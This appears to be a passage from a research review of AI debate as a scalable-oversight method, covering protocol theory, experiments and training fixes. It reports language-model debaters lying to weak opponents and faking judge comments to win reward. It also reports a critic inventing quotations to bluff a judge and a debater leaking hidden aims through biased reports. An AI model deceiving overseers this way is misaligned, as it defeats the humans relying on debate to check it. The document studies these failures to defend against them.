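Soundness doesn't require stability, but it is weaker in that it only guarantees a Bob suited to Alice's particular strategy. For every strategy Alice might use, some Bob limits her average payoff to roughly the answer reward times the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs only moderately more computation than she does if the number of subclaims per step is small, although the bound on his computation grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim. A different Alice may require a different Bob, just as every move in rock-paper-scissors can be beaten but no single move beats all the others.

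The matching equilibrium concept is the Stackelberg equilibrium. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and plays a best response. The leader chooses the strategy that does best given that response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when Alice leads, she answers nearly all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, provided she can almost always find a stable argument that she can answer. The definition excludes weak opponents because the follower always plays a best or nearly best response.

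Lying can earn more reward than honesty against a weak estimator, because the answer reward is given for agreeing with the estimator and so favors the truth only when the estimator is right. Suppose Alice knows that Bob gives a 90% chance to a false claim. She collects the answer reward 90% of the time if she endorses the claim, but only 10% of the time if she rejects it. The protocol doesn't require her later statements to agree with her answer, so in both cases she can then say that Bob's probability is too high and earn the same amount from his error. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the answer reward is 1/256, so the false answer gains her about 0.003 on average. She gives up nothing for this gain, though it is tiny compared with the largest possible reward in the last round, which is 1.

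The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, and training would have to produce him. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the truth, so nobody could carry out the construction on a hard problem. Bob's guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Alice may still gain by lying on some of them.

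Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded, because the payoff falls below a known threshold if she can't support her answers. This works if Bob's strategy is close to a best response to hers. If Bob is predictably wrong, her payoff could be high because she has learned to share his mistakes.

### A protocol in which honesty is dominant

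A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the opponent does. A debater with a dominant honest strategy could ignore its opponent's weaknesses. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) claim that a new protocol gives debaters such a strategy. The protocol covers the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question rather than on average.

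Alice again answers the question and splits it into subclaims, but now she also labels each one true or false. Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive, meaning that a few wrong labels could overturn the conclusion. If it is, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim a human can check, and Alice wins if the human agrees with her.

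Li and colleagues consider a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice labels two thirds of the papers as supportive. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she must have mislabelled at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one paper at random from the two thirds she labelled as supportive. His chance of picking a mislabelled one is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4.

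One sample therefore misses the lie up to three quarters of the time, but ten independent samples catch it with at least 94% probability, and sixteen with about 99%. If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers supported her, a single false label could have decided the outcome, and Bob would have had to check all 50. His sensitivity check rules out such arguments.

An argument's sensitivity is the quantity ρ from prover-estimator debate. It is 4 when Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her, and 50 when she says that 50 of 99 do. In an argument with d levels, one run of the debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1/64, so about 300 runs are enough to catch a false answer 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would require 970,299 human judgments.

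The claim of dominance holds for Alice if she can find the right answer and support it with an argument that isn't too sensitive. She then wins with certainty against every Bob, even the weakest, so no lie could do better.

Once Alice has given a false answer, perhaps by mistake, she can win only with false labels, because she loses at once if her labels don't add up to her answer, and correct ones wouldn't. Even a perfect Bob may miss the lie in up to 63 of 64 runs in the three-level example, so a single run can't serve as the test. Repeating the run helps only if Bob samples properly. If he always picked the most famous papers, he would never catch an Alice who mislabelled only obscure ones.

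A true answer may also lack a suitable argument. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and Alice has no other way to defend it. If she reports this, she fails the sensitivity check and loses. If she says that 66 papers support it, she passes, and a single sample exposes one of her 16 false labels only 24% of the time. Exaggerating the evidence for a true claim therefore wins more often than honesty, even against a perfect Bob, so honesty isn't a dominant strategy here. With seventeen samples, a careful Bob would catch her about 99% of the time, but a negligent one might still let her through. The theorem excludes such questions, and Li and colleagues consider it reasonable to distrust arguments that are so sensitive to human judgment.

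Bob's prescribed strategy, sampling at random, is only approximately dominant. If he knew which papers Alice had mislabelled, he would catch her more often by picking one of those. After enough runs the difference hardly matters, because random sampling almost always catches her too.

In this protocol, Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. He has to understand how the conclusion depends on them, calculate the probabilities and follow them. For arguments with few subclaims per step, an ordinary program could do this, leaving no poorly trained opponent for Alice to exploit. Developers would still have to pay for enough runs. Li and colleagues prove that if every step of an argument with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that can only ask humans for their judgments needs at least on the order of ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, ten questions can make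 a judge at most 16 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim than some false one, even if an honest Bob helps choose them.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes removing the opponent and having one AI system prove its claims to the judge. According to the paper, debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, which may not be realistic. Li and colleagues say the results cover computations that can tolerate errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or cases in which those answers have a special mathematical structure. The system has no opponent to exploit, but it also has no opponent to point out its lies, so catching them depends entirely on the judge's own checks.

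### Choosing among winning strategies

Even a debater that can't win more often by lying may have several strategies that win equally often, and it can choose among them to pursue a second aim, a possibility that Holland and colleagues study. In their example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can choose accurate evidence that establishes the danger and also points to poor maintenance.

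They analyse this in the doubly-efficient protocol with variable human answers. Alice knows a hidden fact with two possible values. She slightly raises all her reported probabilities for one value and slightly lowers them for the other. With K = 1, an honest Bob objects to biases smaller than 1/2,400 only by chance. If her plan would end in yes 70% of the time, her chance of winning stays between about 68.8% and 71.3%.

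Each biased report reveals almost nothing, but the total information revealed over the debate grows with the number of steps times the square of the bias. A bias of 1/2,400 therefore needs on the order of several million steps to reveal most of the hidden fact. Holland and colleagues also show that a debater can reveal information without making any inexact statement, because when several answers are correct, the one it returns can depend on the hidden fact.

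The debater in the bridge example chooses, from strategies that win about equally often, the one that serves its other aim, much as a player in the earlier game of left and right chooses among minimax strategies. But that player gains points only if the opponent makes a mistake, while the debater benefits even if its opponent plays exactly as prescribed. The debater's other aim isn't part of the zero-sum score, so the opponent has no reason to stop the debater from achieving it.

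The debater doesn't need to lie either, since all its statements about the bridge may be true. Its biased probabilities are deliberately inexact, but they don't help it win. A protocol that made honesty dominant would remove winning as a reason to lie, but could still leave a debater free to choose which truths to tell.

Holland and colleagues propose an additional check, in which Bob may also object if Alice's reports have been off in the same direction over a window of recent steps. A window of 256 steps can detect a steady bias at the limit of what the ordinary check allows, and detecting a bias half as large requires a window four times as long. An unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time, while one with a detectable bias wins at most once in 150 debates. The check looks only for steady biases, so a debater might avoid it by alternating between high and low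 reports in a pattern that the reader knows. The check also requires Bob to object, and if he is rewarded only for winning, he will learn to do so only if he meets debaters with such biases in training.

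## Experiments with language-model debaters of unequal skill

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a debater lies more often to opponents it has found to be weak. The closest evidence comes from studies that vary the skill of debaters or judges and studies that train debaters to win. Poker experiments add some evidence on whether language models adjust to their opponents.

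In most debate experiments, debaters can't choose whether to defend a false answer. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) are typical in giving each debater one of two opposing statements, making winning the main objective and forbidding concessions. A debater that argues for the false statement under these rules may be lying, but it didn't choose which statement to defend.

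### False answers against stronger and weaker opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how skill gaps affect four games between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat the overseer. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings determines each player's chance of winning:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

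where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is its adversary's. With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues gave every model a separate rating for each role in each game. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, for which they used scores from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

In the debate game Engels and colleagues studied, the overseer is the judge, so they measured the gap between the judge and the debaters. Two debaters argued for assigned, opposite answers over three rounds. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' rating stayed flat as their ability rose. Each result pairs one judge model with one debater model, so a more capable debater model presumably strengthened both the true and the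 false side. The flat rating is therefore little evidence about a strong liar who faces a weak opponent. When the debaters are 400 points above the judge in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time even with the best number of intermediate models to bridge the gap, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses.

Their version of the party game Mafia is closer to a contest between a liar and those who might catch the lie. Five villagers try to identify one secret Mafia member through discussion and voting. More capable models played both roles better, but detection improved faster than deception. A given liar therefore did better against less capable villagers. But the villagers are both opponents and judges, so the results don't show whether a lie worked because opponents failed to expose it or because judges were willing to believe it.

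General ability doesn't always make a model better at deceiving. In another game, one model hid a flaw in a program and another model inspected the code. More capable models were better at writing flaws that worked, but once they had a working flaw, they were no better at getting it past the inspector.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, varied the strength of the debaters. They built 23 debaters from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Mixtral, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the best, and rated them by having them debate each other. The most persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Judges were also more accurate when more persuasive debaters argued against copies of themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results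 in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, but only on reading comprehension, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

These results favor debate, but they compare a debater's success on the true side with its success on the false side. A strong debater could do better overall when arguing for the true answer and still win with false answers more often against weak opponents than strong ones. An Elo model assumes this, since it gives every debater a better chance against a lower-rated opponent.

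Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, didn't assign sides. A proposer answered a programming or logic problem, and a critic, played by the same model, decided whether to agree. A weaker judge then ruled on whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averaged the two, so that a judge couldn't do well by always agreeing. These are the changes in that score when they added the critic:

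| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. In the other three pairings, the critic reduced the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points.

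The two groups differed in whether the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. In the two pairings where it couldn't, the judge also checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony instead of a claim to verify. A weak opponent might therefore help a liar both by missing the lie and by making the judge check less, although the judges' verdicts in these pairings were no worse overall.

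This is some of the best available evidence that false answers survive more often when the opponent is weak, but it has two limitations. The five pairings differ in more than the critic's skill, and Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. The false answers were also presumably mostly mistakes, since the proposer was trying to solve the problem and wasn't being trained to win. A deliberate liar could choose false claims that a particular critic tends to miss.

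### Which tactics survive training

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations, not the full stories. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. In self-play, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, and training made it favor the one that left the judge more confident in the side the model was defending.

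After this training, the model won 82.5% of its debates against its starting version. In debates between two copies of the model on 433 test questions, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When one side must defend a true answer and the other a false one, the false side wins whenever the judge is wrong, so training made false answers slightly less successful. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time, so the false side won about 23% of debates.

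The accuracy figures come from debates between equally strong opponents, while the 82.5% figure comes from unequal ones but combines debates in which a model defended the true answer with those in which it defended the false one. Each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping answers, and a model won if the judge's average confidence in it was above 50%. For example, if the judge is 90% confident in the trained model when it defends the truth and 20% confident when it defends the falsehood, the average is 55% and the trained model wins overall, even though its false answer lost. Counting the two sides separately would show whether false answers win more often against the weaker model, and the tournament already contains the debates needed to do this.

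Rebuttals made little difference in this experiment. The judge was just as accurate after debates with only one speech per side, in which neither debater could answer the other. When two models argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, accuracy was 75%, 2 percentage points lower than in debate. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that further speeches after the critic's opening had no measurable effect. Weak opponents in Arnesen and colleagues' debates may have been weak because they found poor evidence for the truth, rather than because they failed to expose lies.

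In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward behavior that earns more reward. Alice, the first debater, solves a maths problem and chooses her own answer, and Bob criticises her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges eight times whether her final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's is the rest. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles and learns from both. The researchers used the known correct answers only for evaluation.

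When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments into her solutions that appeared to come from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. When she trained with Bob, these tactics didn't appear, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that, whereas it had peaked at 72.6% without Bob.

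Having no opponent is the extreme case of a weak opponent, with a catch rate of zero. The comparison therefore shows that training can find deceptive tactics that work only because nobody objects. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic, which didn't learn alongside Alice, did no better than runs without a critic. Perhaps Alice learned what this critic missed, as a player might against an opponent with fixed habits. But Kenton and colleagues don't describe her tactics in these runs, and the critic may have been poor from the start.

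Bob became less honest during training. At first he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Because he earned only what Alice lost, conceding lowered his reward. Against the normal judge he mostly pointed out skipped steps or quibbled over the wording of the problem, and the quibbles seldom won him a majority of the verdicts. But without a word limit, he soon won nearly every debate by writing at length, which the judge favored.

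The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then easily persuaded it by making up quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge focus more on the mathematics, and both the judge and Alice became more accurate, although her replies also became accusatory and full of capital letters. Rebuttals may therefore matter more against an opponent that has learned to bluff a weak judge than they did in the experiments of Arnesen and Elasky.

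Kenton and colleagues also tested what happens to debaters that start out lying. When they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, but during training she began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Her peak accuracy was similar to that of an Alice with normal instructions. But when they told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training. Whether a debater kept lying depended on whether its lies won, regardless of its instructions.

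An opponent can also recognise a false answer and still fail to expose it. In a separate experiment, Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when the reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. The catch rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the opponent, and a competent opponent could be weak only in front of a particular judge.

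Kenton and colleagues varied the opponent's strength somewhat by pairing Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier or later in training. Alice became better at beating a given Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob improved against a given Alice over roughly the first 25%. They saw no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues feared. But the opponents were only 5% of training apart, and the published win rates don't separate Alice's correct answers from her false ones.

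Alice also had no way in this training to recognise a weaker Bob and lie only to him, because she had to submit her solution before Bob wrote anything and always faced the current version of the same model. She could still learn to tell lies that this Bob usually missed.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) seem at first to have found a debater that learned to exploit its opponent. They used reinforcement learning to train the prover in prover-estimator debate, and their abstract reports "degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses". The estimator was the prover's opponent in the experiment, although the abstract describes it as evaluating the debaters, as a judge would. Separate, stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the debates by ruling on the last subclaim.

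Evidence that the prover exploited the estimator would therefore be directly relevant to lying against weak opponents. The published results don't show this, although the estimator was weak and had plenty to exploit. Both models began as Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and debated reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% despite training after every round of debates. In a sample debate with a larger, 3B model, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage.

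The prover didn't learn to exploit the weak estimator. Its average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior hardly changed from the original model's. With the 3B model and an 8B model, its reward hovered near zero. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou write that a prover that never learned would probably have behaved much the same. Their experiment is evidence that small models can fail to learn this game, but it doesn't settle whether a more capable prover would exploit a weak estimator.

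### Do language models adjust to their opponents?

A debater can lie selectively only if it notices that one opponent is weaker than another and acts on the difference. Poker tests both abilities, and bluffing resembles lying to win.

*Readable Minds* (2026) compared poker-playing language models that could keep notes between hands with models that couldn't. Those with notes changed their play about twice as much over a session (0.51 compared with 0.27 on a combined measure). Some of them also tailored their deception to the opponent, bluffing because their notes led them to expect a fold. The paper distinguishes these bluffs from simple ones.

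The models' notes on their opponents weren't very accurate. Of 56 labels the models gave opponents, 55.4% matched the direction in which the opponent's play differed from the norm, which isn't significantly better than chance. The models gave stronger descriptions to opponents whose play differed more from the norm, so the notes did contain some information. A debater with notes of this quality might lie to the wrong opponents.

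Language models also misjudge their chances in debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), both sides put their chance of winning above 75% in 61.7% of debates between different models, so at least one side must have been far too confident. Even in debates between copies of the same model, both did so 35.0% of the time. When the debaters were told their chance was 50%, neither side went above 75% in most debates, but in 56.7% of them both still put it between 51% and 75%. Overconfidence could lead a debater to tell a lie that its opponent will catch, or to see no need to lie because it already expects to win honestly.

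Other poker studies ask the models to adapt, so they test whether a model can adapt more than whether it would adapt unprompted. *EpiAgent* (2026) tells a model that Kuhn poker players fall into four types and asks it to infer its opponent's type, predict the next move and plan accordingly. The model has only five hands in which to do this. *Game Arena* (2026) instructs ten models to follow an equilibrium strategy by default and deviate only to exploit an opponent's tendencies. The models receive the full history of earlier hands, and each pair plays 20,000 hands. This instruction resembles safe exploitation, but nothing limits how much a model may risk when it deviates.

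*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) found that adaptation is hard to measure, even in a program that learns its opponent's habits over a 2,000-hand match and serves as a baseline for language models. Against an exploitable opponent, the program adapted within the first 1,000 hands, so comparing the two halves of the match would miss most of its learning. In Leduc poker against a near-equilibrium opponent, its average reward fell by 0.16 per hand from the first half to the second. The program had ignored how the opponent's choices depended on its hidden card, and the best response to this faulty model was itself exploitable. A debater that noticed that its opponent misses lies, but not which kinds it misses, could make the same mistake.

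Debaters that can choose a side adapt to the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used moral dilemmas and contested opinions instead of factual questions. They put each question to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times, and again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's position was stable and treated these positions as the models' beliefs. They then told each model about a judge who would probably disagree with it and asked which side it wanted to defend.

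All four models often abandoned their own position for the one the judge seemed to prefer, but they seldom did so when they received no description of the judge. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to selective lying, because to win, the models chose to argue for something they apparently didn't believe. However, they were responding to the judge, and the experiment didn't vary what they knew about the opponent's skill. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models did so more often with one.

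In the debates, every model was more persuasive when it defended its own belief. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time no matter which models were debating. The judge may have shared many of the debaters' beliefs, in which case a model arguing against those beliefs would lose even if it had no difficulty lying. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the arguing model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

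### An experiment that would test selective lying

A direct test would let a debater choose its answer and would vary only how well the opponent catches lies. The opponents' own arguments should be equally good. Otherwise, honesty might win more often against some opponents, and the debater might lie less to them for that reason alone. Researchers could use one strong critic and replace its objections to lies with harmless remarks in a fixed share of debates. Changing that share would let the same critic stand in for opponents with catch rates of 10%, 40%, 50% and 90%.

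In an even contest in the worked model, lying pays if the catch rate is below 44%, so a debater interested only in winning would treat these opponents as follows:

| Opponent's catch rate | Chance of winning with a lie | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Lie |
| 40% | 54% | Lie |
| 50% | 45% | Honesty |
| 90% | 9% | Honesty |

The opponents at 40% and 50% would show how closely the debater follows the payoffs, because they are almost equally skilled but call for different choices. Researchers would first have to measure the real chances of winning, and for this they could assign sides as existing experiments do. The main experiment could then go as follows:

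1. The researchers measure the debater's beliefs on a set of factual questions, using the method of Ren and colleagues.
2. They show the debater transcripts of earlier debates involving its next opponent, including some in which other debaters lied. A control group sees transcripts of a different opponent under the same name.
3. The debater chooses an answer and argues for it. The judge stays the same throughout.
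4. The researchers count a lie whenever the debater's answer or a statement contradicts its measured beliefs.
5. Halfway through a series, they change the opponent's catch rate without telling the debater.

If the debater lies more to weak opponents only when it has seen the right transcripts, it is using evidence about the opponent. The control group rules out a general tendency to lie more as a series goes on. The change in step 5 tests whether the debater's lying is safe. A strict guarantee of safety requires a debater that has gained nothing from its opponent's mistakes to be honest from the start. One that lies anyway may still limit its losses by becoming honest again soon after the opponent starts catching it. The experiment should measure its lie rate over short stretches of debates, since an average over half the series could hide a quick reaction.

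A second version would leave out the transcripts, so the debater would have to test its opponent by telling a few lies. Comparing the two versions would show whether debaters look for weaknesses themselves or only use those they are told about.

Researchers would need about 200 independent debates per opponent to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between lie rates of 10% and 20% at the 5% significance level. For rates of 2% and 4%, they would need about 1,100. Debates in which the debater remembers earlier rounds aren't independent, so the experiment would need many separate series. Using the same questions with every opponent, much as *Game Arena* reuses the same deals, would reduce the effect of luck.

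The debater should take the test both before and after reinforcement learning against a mixture of these opponents. Before training, an instruction to win may have little effect on its choices. If it lies more often against weak opponents than against others after training but not before, the reward for winning is the likely cause, especially if a second copy trained only against careful opponents doesn't do the same.

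An opponent that goes silent at random may also look artificial, and a model that suspects a test might behave more honestly than usual. Researchers could repeat the experiment with smaller language models as the weak opponents, which would be more realistic. But these models would probably be worse at arguing as well as at checking claims. An honest debater would then beat them more often, so researchers would have to account for this before comparing how often the tested model lied.

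## Training methods that could remove the reason to lie

Reinforcement learning shifts a model toward whatever earned more reward, on average, against the opponents it met in training. This process doesn't require safety in the game-theoretic sense. A debater can lie without first receiving gifts, and training doesn't penalize a strategy that would fail against an opponent the debater never meets. In the worked model, a lie wins 80% of debates against a weak opponent and 10% against a strong one, whereas honesty wins 50% against either. If one opponent in five is strong, lying wins 66% of debates, so training would favor it.

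### The cycle of honesty and forgetting

Opponents may become weak because the debaters are honest. This could start the training cycle that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies, so lying can win debates again. They know of no theory that guarantees self-play will converge to optimal play instead of cycling.

Complete honesty is unstable in the worked model if checking even slightly lowers the opponent's chance of beating an honest debater. Suppose careful checking takes up words that the opponent could have used for its own case, so that an honest debater beats a careful opponent 52% of the time instead of 50%. Checking then helps the opponent only if the debater lies in more than one debate out of 36, and lying helps the debater only if the opponent checks in fewer than five debates out of 12. At equilibrium, the debater lies and the opponent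 checks at exactly these rates. If the debater never lied, the opponent would do better by not checking, and the debater would soon benefit from lying again. Simple learning rules often circle around this kind of equilibrium without settling on it, as they do in matching pennies.

Irving and colleagues see a related dilemma. Debate is safer if debaters stay honest throughout training, but it is also safer if opponents can correct a sudden return to lying. Debaters with only the first protection probably can't withstand a large disturbance.

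Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling, but about a quarter of Alice's answers were wrong even at her peak, so Bob always had false answers to practise on. Forgetting seems more likely with a debater that is nearly always right.

### Equal opponents

In self-play, a debater can't gain from being the stronger model, because its opponent is a copy. *SPADE* (2026) traces the method from the backgammon program TD-Gammon to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Fixed rules decide who wins those games, but a debater has to convince a judge who can be wrong.

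Equal skill doesn't ensure a high catch rate. Suppose a model catches 30% of its copy's lies, and the lies it misses win 90% of the time. Lying then wins 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of debates against an honest copy, so both copies have a reason to lie. More training may improve lying and checking equally, leaving the catch rate at 30%. An equally skilled opponent may also be unable to find the false step in an obfuscated argument.

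Win rates can't reveal this problem, because two copies of a debater split their wins whether both lie or both are honest. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. Both early and late in training, the current model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. Developers have to measure how often debaters lie and how often those lies are caught to see whether debaters are becoming more honest.

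Self-play also needs fair roles, or at least a correction for unfair ones. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters could speak simultaneously, though this may be harder to learn, or that the second speaker could receive bonus points, as in Go. The *SPIRAL* experiments instead corrected for unfair roles during training, by comparing each reward with the average for that role in that game. Without this step, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, which shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. A debater that stopped reasoning this way would presumably catch few lies.

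### Past opponents and trained attackers

One remedy for the cycle is to save earlier versions of the debaters and draw some opponents from this pool. A debater that goes back to lying then meets some earlier opponents that could still expose lies. Opponents also keep practising against earlier debaters that lied. In the checking example, meeting an old liar in one debate out of 20 would make checking worthwhile, even if the current debater never lied.

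Irving and colleagues write that such pools sometimes prevent bad cycles, but aren't guaranteed to and aren't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a pool, but later versions did not.

A pool can also make lying more successful, because it includes opponents that never learned to check. Suppose it holds three versions from early in training, four careful ones, and three that have forgotten how to expose lies. If lying wins 10% of debates against the careful versions and 80% against the other six, it wins 52% overall, slightly more than honesty. Replacing one weak version with another careful one lowers this to 45%. Developers would therefore have to choose versions by how often they catch lies instead of saving one at regular intervals.

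Another weakness of saved opponents is that they no longer learn. In the *SPIRAL* experiments, models that trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised their win rate from 0% after 16 steps to 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. *SPIRAL* interprets this as evidence that the models exploited a static opponent. The win rate alone doesn't establish that, since a player who gets better at the game in general also wins more. But these models improved less on separate reasoning tests than models trained by self-play, which suggests that some of what they learned worked only against that opponent. A varied pool should be harder to exploit than a single fixed opponent, because a lie has to get past many different checkers.

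Developers could instead train an opponent to beat the current debater. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies this idea outside debate by training one language model both to attack and to defend. In debate, such an attacker might learn to expose lies that ordinary opponents miss.

It might also learn to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to have this result by default unless the developers restrict the players. They limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words, but at 150 he still dominated some debates with bold text and emphatic language. Tighter limits leave less room to explain a subtle error, so they could lower the catch rate for subtle lies. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.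 In work they describe by Gould and colleagues (2026), critics made verdicts more accurate, but further optimisation of the critics added little.

An attacker that wins by bluffing also weakens the incentive to be honest. In the worked model, an honest debater beats a careful opponent 50% of the time and a lying one does so 10% of the time, a difference of 40 percentage points. If the attacker wins 80% of debates by bluffing, whatever the debater does, an honest debater wins 10% and a lying one 2%, a difference of 8 points.

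### Strong opponents in the mix

Not every opponent has to be strong for honesty to pay. If a share s of the opponents is strong, lying wins with probability 0.8 − 0.7s, which falls below the 0.5 for honesty once s exceeds 3/7:

| Share of strong opponents | Average chance of winning with a lie |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 1/5 | 66% |
| 3/7 | 50% |
| 3/5 | 38% |

The required share of strong opponents depends on how often lying wins against them. If lying still won 40% of debates against them, they would have to make up more than three quarters of the mix.

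In some games, developers can adjust an opponent's strength directly. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) trains language models on games such as Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, against opponents ranging from random players to programs that search ahead. For debate, a strong opponent could be a larger model, or the same model with more time to think or with access to the correct answer. Using a larger model stops being an option when the debater is already the most capable model available.

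Mixing strong and weak opponents works only if the debater can't tell them apart. If half of them are strong, a debater that always recognises which kind it faces can win 65% of its debates by lying only to the weak ones. If it guesses correctly only 80% of the time, it still wins 58%. Selective lying beats complete honesty at any accuracy above 4/7, or 57%. If 70% of opponents are strong, this threshold rises to 76%.

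Hiding an opponent's name won't be enough if its style identifies it. Developers could have another model rewrite all statements in the same style, but weak arguments would still look weak. They could also require the debater to commit to an answer before it hears from its opponent. Irving and colleagues tested early commitment in their game with handwritten digits. With six pixels revealed, a liar who had to name a false label at the start won 11.1% of the time, whereas one who could settle on a label later won 25.6%. With four pixels, the figures were 14.8% and 40.3%. Both sides in this game were equally strong, so the liar gained by adapting to the pixels already shown, not to the opponent's skill. The same rule would still prevent a debater from choosing a false answer only after seeing that its opponent is weak, but it wouldn't prevent the debater from later telling new lies in support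 of a true answer.

Removing the debater's memory between debates would stop it from testing an opponent with a few lies and then exploiting what it learned. It would also have no record of gifts that it could risk. However, training changes the model's weights, so the debater would still learn whether lying helps it win on average. It could also use the subject of the question to guess how strong its opponent is. Suppose 60% of opponents check carefully in general, but only 20% do so on questions about chemistry. Lying on every question would win 38% of debates overall, but lying only on chemistry questions would win 66% of chemistry debates. Developers would therefore need enough strong opponents for every kind of question, including kinds where they don't know that their opponents are weak.

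### Penalties for exposed lies

A penalty can deter lies even when most of them succeed. Suppose a lie always wins unless the opponent exposes it, and honesty wins half the time. If a win is worth 1 and an exposed lie costs P, a debater that lies earns an average of (1 − c) − cP at a catch rate of c. With c = 0.2 this is 0.8 − 0.2P, which is less than 0.5 only if P is more than 1.5. The penalty must therefore exceed one and a half times the value of a win. It has to grow quickly as the catch rate falls:

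| Catch rate | Penalty needed, in wins |
|---|---|
| 40% | More than 0.25 |
| 20% | More than 1.5 |
| 10% | More than 4 |
| 1% | More than 49 |

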